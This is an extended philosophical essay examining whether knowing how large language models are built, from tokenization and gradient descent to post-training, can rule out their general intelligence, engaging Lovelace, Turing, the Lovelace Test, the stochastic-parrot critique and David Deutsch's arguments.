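# Can Knowing How a Language Model Is Built Rule Out General Intelligence in It?

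## What is known about how a language model is built

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). They usually then train it further to answer questions, reason and use tools. Researchers disagree about whether such a system is, or could become, generally intelligent, which loosely means able to think competently across an open-ended range of problems. Some who deny this use an argument that requires no testing. They say that people made the system, know how they made it, and never put an intelligence in it.

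This is an argument from construction. In standard form:

1. We know how engineers build a language model.
2. Nothing in that construction is general intelligence, and nothing in it produces general intelligence.
3. So a language model lacks general intelligence.

The second premise is nearly enough to establish the conclusion on its own. The first premise supports the second, because someone who did not know how the system was built could hardly claim to have ruled anything out. The second premise depends mostly on the word "produces". Bread is made from ingredients that are not themselves bread, so a sceptic has to show that the ingredients of a language model do not yield general intelligence even after they are processed.

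Both premises have defenders. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) write that we know the mechanistic structure of such networks "because we designed and built them". They are disputing the idea that neural networks are mysterious, which is a separate matter from whether the networks are intelligent, but they state the first premise plainly. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun defend a version of the second in an essay quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell and Krakauer also report a 2022 survey of researchers in natural-language processing on whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computation, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered,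 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Understanding is not quite the same as general intelligence, but the survey shows that people in the field disagreed about what such models could do even though they knew how the models are made.

### From text to a prediction

Training starts with text, which a program cuts into tokens that need not match the units of grammar. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model whose tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". They think this inconsistency explains much of why language models can struggle with long sums.

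The tokens then enter the network, which is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic. Its layout is the architecture, and most leading models use one called the transformer. In outline, the network replaces each token with a list of numbers (a vector) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and blends their vectors accordingly; for the word "it", a high score might fall on the noun that "it" refers to. A further operation, the feedforward layer, transforms each vector on its own. After the last block the network computes one score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

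pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

What the engineers leave open is the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its vectors at each stage. These start at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Training improves them by reference to a score called the next-token loss, which is the average, over all the positions in the text, of

−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

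Suppose the training text contains "The cat is on the mat", and the network gives the correct tokens these probabilities (the figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones):

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is | on | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| The cat is on | the | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| The cat is on the | mat | 0.125 | 2.079 |

The loss over these positions is the average of the last column, 1.386. If a change in the weights raised the probability of "mat" from 0.125 to 0.25, the loss would fall to 1.155. A network that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a loss of about 11.5.

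Gradient descent is the method for finding such changes. For each weight, the training program works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed very slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The program repeats this over the whole body of text. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

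This training concerns entire passages, though the word "next" can suggest that it concerns only very short stretches of text. Multiplying the three probabilities in the table gives 1/64, the probability the network assigns to the whole phrase "on the mat" after "The cat is", and the three losses add up to −log(1/64). Lowering the loss on each token therefore raises the probability of the whole passage. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows similarly that producing a document by repeated next-token prediction is statistically equivalent to producing the full document.

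### Training after the first stage

This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a list in a textbook would. Engineers change this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the same weights on instructions paired with good responses.

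Reinforcement learning comes next and uses a different score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and engineers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The training program then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. For mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the human judges by checking whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

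Suppose a model generates eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and two reach the right answer. Each right solution earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the two right solutions more likely and those in the other six less likely, according to how far each solution's reward is above or below the average. DeepSeek uses a method of this kind, called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The calculation doesn't use human text as a standard, so a right solution would earn the same reward even if it contained steps that nobody had ever written down.

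*DeepSeek-V4* describes a further stage after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company used those two methods to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained a single model to match the probabilities that the specialists assigned to its outputs. The stages have also begun to overlap. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes deliberately mixing instructions and worked reasoning into a middle stage before post-training, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pretraining mix with about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (program-generated) text. The common description of language models as trained only on internet text is therefore out of date.

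Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, but a good deal can happen around them. Many current models generate a chain of thought, intermediate text that becomes part of the input for whatever follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A system with one listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and arrived at the coffee bean. (Chains of thought can also go wrong, by becoming repetitive or irrelevant.)

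Tools extend the same loop outside the model. Surrounding software treats some outputs as commands, such as a web search, and inserts the results into the next input. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of factual questions, FreshQA, on which adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0%. The model's weights were unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the system around them.

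The remark that a language model "only predicts the next token" correctly describes the pretraining objective. It also correctly describes the form of the output, because even a model in the middle of a long task with tools produces one distribution over tokens after another. But it does not describe everything the training aims at. After reinforcement learning, a token may have a high probability because tokens like it led to correct answers, rather than because a human author would probably have written it there.

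Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that language models are now for answering questions and giving advice, because developers have gone on to optimise them for those tasks. They compare the models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers adapted it for children. WD-40 is their contrasting case. Its makers designed it to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but the three philosophers still class it as a water displacer because, as far as they know, the basic product was never reworked for lubrication. Their argument seems right about what language models are for, but it does not show that the models do those tasks well, let alone that they are intelligent.

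A better reply for the sceptic is that the later stages may only bring out what pretraining put there. *What Broke & Why* itself calls next-token prediction the source of everything the model knows. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Neither observation shows how much each stage contributes to a finished model's ability. Even if pretraining accounted for nearly all of it, the sceptic would still need an argument, beyond the name of the objective, that a network cannot acquire general intelligence while being trained to predict text.

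### Four things that "how it is built" can mean

The first premise of the argument from construction is that we know how a model is built. This can mean knowing its architecture, its training procedure and data, the values of its weights, or the algorithm that the weights carry out, and engineers know these in very different ways.

The people who build a language model know its architecture because they wrote it. Anyone with the training can read the equations in *DeepSeek-V4* and say exactly which operation follows which. But the architecture alone does not determine what a network computes, even when the network has only one unit. Suppose the unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, to a third number b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With b = −1.5 the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With b = −0.5 it computes "or". The architecture is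 the same in both cases, so a person who knew only the architecture could not say which of the two the unit computes.

Engineers also write the training procedure and choose the data, though they can know data on this scale only in a limited sense. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need nearly 190,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens. Outsiders usually know even less. According to *K2-Horizon*, developers who publish a model's weights rarely release the data, the intermediate states and the decisions behind it. *Olmo 3* is an exception, since its developers published the training data and the weights from intermediate points in training.

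DeepSeek has put its weights on the internet, so anyone can download the file and look up the billionth number. But nobody chose that number, and nobody, including DeepSeek's engineers, can tell what it is for by looking at it.

That leaves the algorithm, the procedure a trained network uses to get from its input to its output. Take the text "17 × 23 =", where the correct continuation is "391". Raising the probability of "391" lowers the loss, whether the weights store the answer or carry out the multiplication. The two procedures can give identical results on problems that occur in the training text, but their results differ on problems that don't. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that the training objective tells us little about how a model fulfils it. To find out, researchers have to run experiments on the model's behaviour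 or its internal activity, and interpretability research has so far recovered parts of some learned algorithms.

Such discoveries sometimes show that a model is less capable than it seemed. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", predicted the correct answer. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. Nobody could have inferred this from BERT's architecture or training objective, so it took an experiment to find out what training had produced in this particular case.

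Guest and colleagues write that we know a network's structure, its role and the function it has to approximate. They are right, but none of these is the algorithm the network uses. They add that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", behaves in ways we cannot predict, and that experts understand how such systems work regardless. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats unpredictability as a sign of something deep, but it does not quite address whether we know the algorithm. A person could predict a network's output perfectly well without knowing whether it multiplies or looks up the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of current models "remain poorly understood".

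The argument needs "how it is built" to mean the same thing in both premises. The first premise is true of the architecture and the training procedure, but the second concerns what they produce, which is a set of weights that carry out some algorithm. If engineers do not know the algorithm, they cannot have examined it and found no general intelligence there. Millière and Buckner conclude that many disputes of this kind cannot be settled from the general characteristics of untrained models. They call it the "redescription fallacy" to deny a capacity merely because a low-level description of the system is available.

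None of this is evidence that the algorithm is intelligent. It could turn out to be a vast collection of shortcuts like BERT's. A sceptic could also rescue the argument from construction without inspecting any trained model, by proving that no setting of the weights in this architecture would amount to general intelligence, or that training could never reach such a setting. Either proof would require much more than knowing that engineers built the system.

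### What the argument means by general intelligence

The other phrase that has to keep its meaning is "general intelligence". Three senses are common:

- **Breadth and depth of ability:** competence across a very wide range of problems, at a high level in each.
- **Human-level performance at most work:** the capacity to do most of the jobs people do, about as well as they do them.
- **The power to create new explanations:** the capacity that the physicist David Deutsch regards as the essence of the matter.

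The term "general-purpose AI" is weaker than any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for any system that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specific function, and few people would deny that language models qualify.

Showing that language models lack general intelligence in Deutsch's sense would not show that an accountant's job is safe from them. Suppose a sceptic argues that nothing in the construction of a language model creates new explanations or produces anything that does. If so, language models lack general intelligence in Deutsch's sense. But if the sceptic then tells an accountant that her job is safe for this reason, the meaning of "general intelligence" has changed. The conclusion needs the further premise that most work, or at least accountancy, requires new explanations. That is a claim about jobs, and no fact about transformers can establish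 it.

People on the other side can make the same mistake. Leading models score above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These scores are some evidence of breadth, though weaker evidence than they would be for a student, since a model may have seen the questions in training. But anyone who uses them to refute the sceptic about explanations is answering a claim the sceptic did not make.

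The plausibility of the second premise also depends on which sense of general intelligence is meant. If it means breadth, training on text about nearly everything could plausibly produce a fair amount of it, and the sceptic has to explain why it would not. If it means creating new explanations, the sceptic starts from a stronger position, because pretraining rewards agreement with text that already exists. Reinforcement learning weakens that position somewhat, since it rewards a correct result even if no one has reached it in the same way before. How much weaker the position becomes depends on what the trained models turn out to do.

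## The claim that a computer only does what it was programmed to do

People used the argument from construction against computers long before language models existed, usually by saying that a computer only does what it was programmed to do. They often trace this claim to Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In Note G, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She adds that it can follow an analysis but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

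### What Lovelace meant

Readers disagree about whether Lovelace meant all machines or only the Analytical Engine. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, attribute to her the view that we should believe computers have minds only when they originate things. But her passage is about the Analytical Engine, not computers in general, and she opens it by warning against exaggerated ideas of that engine's powers. When she asks whether the engine could follow mathematical analysis in its whole extent, she says that only building and using it could give an answer that satisfies everyone. This suggests she did not think the design alone was enough to determine what the machine could do.

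There is also a case for the broader reading. The Analytical Engine was a general-purpose computer, and Alan Turing argued that any such machine, given enough storage and speed, can imitate any other digital computer. Any limit that applied in principle to Babbage's engine would therefore apply to all digital computers. By the same reasoning, if some digital computer can originate something, so could Babbage's engine. Turing, following the physicist Douglas Hartree, concluded that Lovelace had no evidence that the engine had this power, but that it might have had it anyway. The narrow reading fits her words better, but the general argument has had many defenders since and is worth assessing regardless of who held it first.

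Lovelace also distinguishes ordering a procedure from knowing its results, which the slogan tends to merge. In Note F she remarks that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that we know the series of operations. For example, in Note G she sets out how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which a formula gives each number in terms of the earlier ones. The engine could continue the sequence indefinitely, and would eventually produce numbers that no person had ever calculated, although a person had specified every step.

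### Turing's replies

Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he also proposed the imitation game. He first considers the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, and asks who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from seeds his teachers planted. This is a fair reply, but a sceptic could accept it about most people's work and still think that somebody has had a new idea.

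Turing prefers the version of the claim in which machines can never take us by surprise. He replies that they surprise him very often, largely because he calculates what to expect of them hastily or not at all. His reply shows that machines can surprise us, but little else, because surprise depends on what the observer expected. Dice surprise people, and a faulty program usually surprises its author more than a working one does. Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to the person rather than the machine. Writers on creativity therefore ask for more than surprise. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, cites the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that a creative system must produce things that are valuable, novel and surprising. *Creative Data Generation* (2023) adds that completely unpredictable output may strike people as nonsense.

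Turing's next reply is better. He thinks the idea that machines cannot surprise us rests on a false assumption, that a mind which learns a fact also learns all its consequences at once. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position. So a program can produce knowledge that its programmer lacked, even if the programmer wrote every rule in it, as Lovelace's remark about unsolved formulae already implies. Knowing the rules therefore doesn't rule out new results, though producing them isn't enough to show intelligence, since a pocket calculator also works out consequences that its owner had not.

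Near the end of the paper, Turing gives the reply that bears most on language models. He suggests that engineers build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of trying to program an adult mind directly. He asks how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answers that learning changes only less fundamental rules, and invites a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. In a language model, the architecture and training procedure stay fixed while the weights change. Turing says the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

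This describes the engineers of a language model fairly well, and it refutes the claim that a programmer must have chosen everything a machine does. It doesn't show that the machine thinks, because a company can be just as ignorant of how its old payroll software works once the people who wrote it have left.

Turing also compares an idea put into an ordinary machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size, where it causes a disturbance that soon dies away. He does not present this as a proof. He thinks a few human minds are "supercritical", so that one idea leads to a whole theory, and he asks whether people could make a machine like that. This is a better question than whether a machine can surprise us, because it concerns what the machine does with an idea rather than what someone expected of it.

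### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn origination into a test. They were dissatisfied with the imitation game because, as they saw it, programmers could do well at it by tricking the judges. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* (2001), gives the exact conditions. An artificial agent A, which a person H designed, passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

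1. A produces an output, o.
2. A produced o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone else with H's knowledge and resources can explain how A produced o by reference to A's architecture, knowledge-base and core functions.

Bringsjord lets H know the system's architecture, its stored knowledge and how its main functions work. H can also freeze the system to inspect it, and can spend months, or even a year or two, on the explanation.

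Bringsjord's own example of failure is BRUTUS, a story-writing program that he built with Ferrucci. It could produce the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." Research had suggested that readers enjoy bizarre images, so its makers gave it a stock of bizarre modifiers, including "bleeding," and a grammar for attaching them to nouns in analogies. Bringsjord says that the sentence came from Ferrucci's work and not from any thinking by BRUTUS, which seems right.

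His other example is less convincing. He imagines that OTTER, a program that searches for proofs, settles a problem that mathematicians have struggled with for decades. He says OTTER fails too, because its designer can explain the proof in terms of the program's knowledge-base (the encoded problem), architecture (a set of search algorithms) and core functions (rules of inference). But the two explanations differ in a way that the test doesn't account for. The explanation of the BRUTUS sentence leads back to an image that a person had prepared, while the explanation of the proof doesn't lead back to anyone who already had it.

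Whether a machine passes the test can depend on what "explain" means. A calculator that displays 391 for 17 × 23 fails under any meaning of the word. A hardware random-number generator, which turns electrical noise into digits, is harder to judge, because its designer can describe the mechanism in full but cannot say why it produced a 7 rather than a 4. The engineers of a language model can also describe its mechanism, and can even record every multiplication that led to a given word, but they usually cannot say why the model produced that word rather than another in terms a person could follow.

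| System | If describing the mechanism counts as an explanation | If the explanation must also show, in terms a person can follow, why this output appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Fails | Fails |
| Hardware random-number generator | Fails | Passes |
| Language model | Fails | Passes for most outputs, at present |

On the lenient standard, which Bringsjord applies to OTTER, every computer program fails whatever it does, so running the test is pointless. Riedl reports a criticism of this kind, that the test is unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build a system could explain its output given enough time. According to this criticism, learning systems fail too, since someone could work out what data would lead to the output. On the strict standard, a language model passes, but so does a box that prints random digits. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) may be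 applying the strict standard when it places generative models closer to passing because no expert is behind their output, although it also requires the system to recognise itself as the originator.

A defender could reply that the output has to be impressive. Bringsjord's own example is a beautifully written story, and he takes the second condition to imply that the machine can produce other stories as good. Requiring quality would exclude the random digits. But quality is not among the three conditions, and if it were added, the test would distinguish creative machines from noisy ones mainly by the quality of their output.

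A deeper problem with relying on the designer's ignorance is that a model can stop passing the test without changing. Suppose a language model writes a good poem on Monday, and nobody can explain how. On Tuesday a researcher traces the computation and publishes a clear account of it. The same model and the same poem would now fail. *Creative Data Generation* describes the related psychological paradox that people may rate an output as less creative once they know the steps that produced it, and raises the related question of why some painters keep their techniques secret. If neuroscientists one day explained how Mozart composed, he would still count as creative, and we would understand how creativity works in one case.

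So creativity cannot consist in ignorance. Ignorance is at most a rough sign that the designer did not supply the output in advance, and it would be better to check that directly, as Bringsjord in effect does with BRUTUS.

Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, no longer involves the designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with a talking cat. A referee confirms that the task is realistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result meets the constraints, and it need not be better than an unskilled person's work. To compare machines, each evaluator adds one constraint per round until the machine fails, and the score is the average round in which it fails. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass. Language models now handle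 requests like the one about the cat with little trouble, which is evidence of flexibility. But Riedl says there is no score at which one could declare a machine intelligent.

### Three meanings of "programmed"

The sentence "it only does what it was programmed to do" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the machine's behaviour follows, deterministically or by known rules, from its program and its input, or that a programmer specified the behaviour. People often use it of language models to mean that the machine copies its training data. One of these can be true of a machine when another is false. For example, a calculator's answer follows from rules that a programmer specified, but it copies nothing, and a photocopier copies pages that its designers never saw.

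If a brain's activity also follows from physical laws, its earlier state and what reaches it through the senses, then either lawful behaviour is compatible with intelligence or nobody is intelligent. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People have no complete set of rules of conduct, but that is no evidence that their bodies escape laws of behaviour. Randomness in the brain wouldn't help the sceptic much either, because the software that draws a language model's next token from its probabilities is also random, and nobody thinks the draw makes the model clever.

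A sceptic can consistently deny that a computer could reproduce how the human mind works. Bringsjord leaves open the possibility that some human reasoning cannot be computed, and he has co-written a book defending uncomputable cognition. But this argument depends on a disputed claim about people, and the fact that computers follow rules does not establish that claim.

The claim that a computer only does what it was programmed to do used to be nearly true of language-processing systems. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (Gómez-Rodríguez, 2025) describes how, until the late 1980s, experts wrote these systems' rules almost entirely by hand, including those of Eliza, an early conversation program. The claim is false of models with learned weights, because no engineer chooses the weights. Gómez-Rodríguez asked a Spanish version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue the words "La Torre de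 Hércules es". The Tower of Hercules is a Roman lighthouse in A Coruña, but the model placed it in Alicante, in Palma de Mallorca and in Catalonia, mistakes that no programmer had written. BLOOM, a larger model of essentially the same kind trained on more data, put it in A Coruña without a programmer correcting those mistakes, although one of its answers also wrongly placed it on an islet.

Engineers chose the training procedure and the data that led to the weights, so someone might object that they specified the model's behaviour. But this uses "specified" to mean only "caused", and in that sense a school specifies its pupils' essays. The objection is stronger for particular behaviours. A developer who trains a model on thousands of examples of polite refusals has specified refusal quite directly, though not the wording of each one. How far a behaviour was specified can therefore vary within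 a single model, so one has to ask about each behaviour separately.

### Copying and the stochastic parrot

Whether a model copies is an empirical question. Gómez-Rodríguez illustrates this with a Markov chain, a much older kind of text generator that chooses each word based on what followed the previous k words in its training text. Suppose k = 2 and the previous words are "unidos de". If "Norteamérica" follows them seven times in a Spanish corpus of a million words, "América" five times and "trabajar" once, the program chooses "Norteamérica" with probability 7/13. When he trains the program on a Spanish Bible, k = 1 produces biblical gibberish, and k = 3 produces nearly correct grammar but a passage that makes no sense as a whole. With k = 10 the output is perfectly coherent because the program is reproducing scripture word for word. A sequence of ten words hardly ever occurs twice in the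 text, so the table usually contains only one possible next word, with probability 1.

A neural network can continue a phrase that never appears in its training text. If the text contains "perdió el control del avión" ("lost control of the plane") but never the same phrase with "aeroplano", another word for a plane, a Markov chain that needs the whole phrase has nothing to look up. A neural model represents the two words by similar vectors, so it can use what it learned from one phrase to continue the other. A system trained to continue text therefore need not copy it, but any given model still may, and researchers have had to measure how much models memorise.

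The best-known form of the claim is the "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Much of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger models, including their energy use and the prejudices in training data too large for anyone to document. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They argue that the text it produces is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, and could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, readers find the text coherent because people habitually assume that somebody meant something by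 the language they read.

When Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", they meant that the models stitch together pieces of language from their training data. People often use the phrase to make the simpler claim that models repeat what they have read. Stitching can produce sentences that nobody has written before, so a new sentence does not refute Bender and her colleagues. They are surely right that fluent text can lead readers to imagine more behind it than there is.

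Training a language model only on text does not establish that it has no model of the world. The text describes things, and a network that represented some of those things accurately might predict the text better. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such representations. The claim that language models lack communicative intention is harder to test and may well be true, but a sceptic who relies on it would still have to explain why a system needs such intentions to solve a wide range of problems.

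## The objection that intelligence would be something for nothing

A sceptic who no longer claims that language models only copy may still object that their intelligence would be something for nothing. Engineers who cannot say how intelligence works would have produced it with some weeks of training. The objection has no standard statement, and people who raise it can mean that nobody can build what nobody understands, or that no more can come out of a machine than went into it. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the other. David Deutsch, for example, thinks that understanding has to come before artificial general intelligence, but he also thinks that evolution and human thought create knowledge that did not exist before.

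### Why Deutsch thinks understanding must come first

Deutsch has no doubt that a machine could think. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) reproduces in shortened form, he argues that artificial general intelligence must be possible because computation is universal. He goes through the steps in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted:

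1. An ordinary computer, until it breaks down or runs out of memory, behaves like a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.
2. A universal Turing machine can compute everything that a universal quantum computer can, though perhaps much more slowly.
3. A universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform.
4. So some program would give a computer the abilities of a brain, which is a physical object.

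Those who think some human reasoning can't be computed, as Bringsjord suspects, will reject the third step or its application to the brain. But even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the program exists. There are 2^1,000,000 possible programs a million bits long, and universality doesn't help anyone choose among them. Deutsch makes the same point to Pinker. A universal machine can be programmed to speak any language, but somebody or something has to create the knowledge of how to do so.

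In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch says that the missing knowledge is philosophical. He thinks that people create explanations by conjecture and criticism, as Karl Popper held, and that nobody yet understands this process well enough to program it. He says that imagining a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. He thinks more computing power would not help, and told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, "if I knew how, I could write the program on my computer today".

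Most people would agree that nobody has a detailed theory of how minds create explanations. But training is a search, so Deutsch has to show that no search could find a program that creates explanations, not just that nobody could write one by hand.

Deutsch argues from how programs are specified. Someone writing a program that converts temperatures can say in advance which output belongs to which input. But if they specified a program that explains dark matter by listing the acceptable explanations, they would already have those explanations, so a program that printed one would not have created anything new. The LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes this passage together with his case against evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, keep the better ones and vary them. Deutsch says that if the goal is a program that can think, whatever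 judges the candidates must also be able to think, so the programmers would need an artificial general intelligence before they could evolve one.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) extends the argument to any method that trains a program to meet a testable objective. He imagines a huge online project in which an AI improves by talking to human judges. This would work only if programs that kept a judge unsure for longer were closer to being people, and he sees no reason to expect that.

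Deutsch is right that a list of acceptable explanations would be useless, but we can also specify a result by stating the conditions it has to meet. A proof checker can accept the first correct proof of a theorem even if the person who wrote the checker had no idea how to find it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion makes the same point about dark matter, arguing that a computer could test proposed explanations against existing data. Another replies that a search also needs a way to tell which wrong candidates are closer to the truth, which is often much harder than recognising a right answer. Deutsch could add that many bad theories fit the data.

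So Deutsch's argument is weak for problems that a program can check and stronger for those where only a thinker can tell good work from bad. But people can judge that work, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses their judgements indirectly to train language models. Deutsch's point about the online project is a good reason to think that people would sometimes reward a program for fooling them. To rule the method out, he would need to defend the much stronger claim that such errors always prevent the training from producing a thinker.

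### What people and nature have made without understanding it

People can build things that nobody understands. They brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They knew what to mix, how warm to keep it and what the result should taste like, but not how the yeast turned the mixture into beer. Engineers have a similar kind of knowledge about training a network.

In an example closer to computing, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm in 1996 to configure a small corner of a programmable chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. He scored each configuration by how well its output separated the tones. After a few thousand generations the circuit did this almost perfectly, without the clock that an engineer would have considered essential. Some of its cells had no connected path to the output, but the circuit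 worked less well when Thompson disabled them. He had specified the task without understanding the solution, and he still couldn't explain parts of it afterwards. Telling two tones apart is a long way from thinking, but the principle behind the objection was supposed to be general.

The most important counterexample is the brain, which was produced by natural selection, a process that understands nothing. In 1868 Robert Mackenzie Beverley, a critic of Darwin, complained that the theory of natural selection put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of absolute wisdom. The theory implied, he wrote, that to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Beverley meant this as a refutation, but Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, replies that he had described Darwin's idea exactly, and that the idea is true. Dennett compares it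 to Turing's discovery that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. In both cases, he argues, competence comes first and comprehension is built out of it.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion makes the same reply to Deutsch's case against evolutionary algorithms, pointing out that the method has worked once, in natural selection, which nobody designed to produce anything that could converse. Natural selection needed no thinking judge, only that some animals left more descendants than others.

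Deutsch agrees that this happened, and calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting anywhere in the universe. He can therefore claim only that human engineers will not get general intelligence this way, and he would have to say what evolution had that they lack. One possible answer is time. *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly's 1994 book on artificial life, argues that to match nature's creativity, artificial evolution would need either immense periods of time or whatever further creative features natural evolution turns out to have.

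The time evolution took is hard to compare with the length of a training run, because the two processes learn at such different rates. Our line separated from that of the chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, or roughly 260,000 generations at 25 years each. A training run on 33 trillion tokens that used 50 million tokens for each adjustment of the weights would make 660,000 adjustments. A generation of living animals is a far richer test than a batch of text, and evolution had already spent hundreds of millions of years on nervous systems. But mutations are undirected, whereas gradient descent calculates a helpful direction for every weight at once. Nobody knows how these differences balance, so evolution's longer time doesn't yet support either side.

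The other answer is that evolution had the right process. Deutsch points out that for hundreds of thousands of years almost nothing improved within any early human's lifetime, so the benefits of innovation can have put little or no selection pressure on their genes. In his view, the pressure came from the benefits of preserving culture. To copy a complicated skill such as making fire, a child had to guess what the adult was trying to achieve and what each action was for, which already takes creativity. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he told Patel that early people probably used creativity to pass on traditions for a long time before they used it for anything else.

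If this is right, selection favoured faithful copying, and creativity evolved as a means to it. A sceptic should therefore hesitate to argue that a network trained to predict human text can learn only to imitate, since Deutsch thinks imitation made us creative. Deutsch could reply that a child sees only a few demonstrations and has to work out their purpose, while a language model sees trillions of tokens and may be able to imitate without working out anything. This is a serious reply and may be correct, but it is a claim about what a network has to learn to predict its training data, and the engineers' lack of a theory of creativity can't settle it.

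In the interview with Naval, Deutsch stresses how different biological evolution is from human creativity. Evolution moves in small steps, and the organism has to survive every one, so it could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, which strike too rarely to exert any selection pressure. A person with an explanation can leap straight to the idea. This is surely true, and it means that evolution produced creatures with an ability that evolution itself lacks. A trained network may likewise have an ability that its training method lacks.

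He also argues that only a small part is missing. In "Creative Blocks", he says that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and a single idea may be all the field needs. A LessWrong commenter objects that if intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees already have A, B and C, then the difference between the species is D, but D alone would be useless. The argument therefore does not show how much else an engineer would have to supply.

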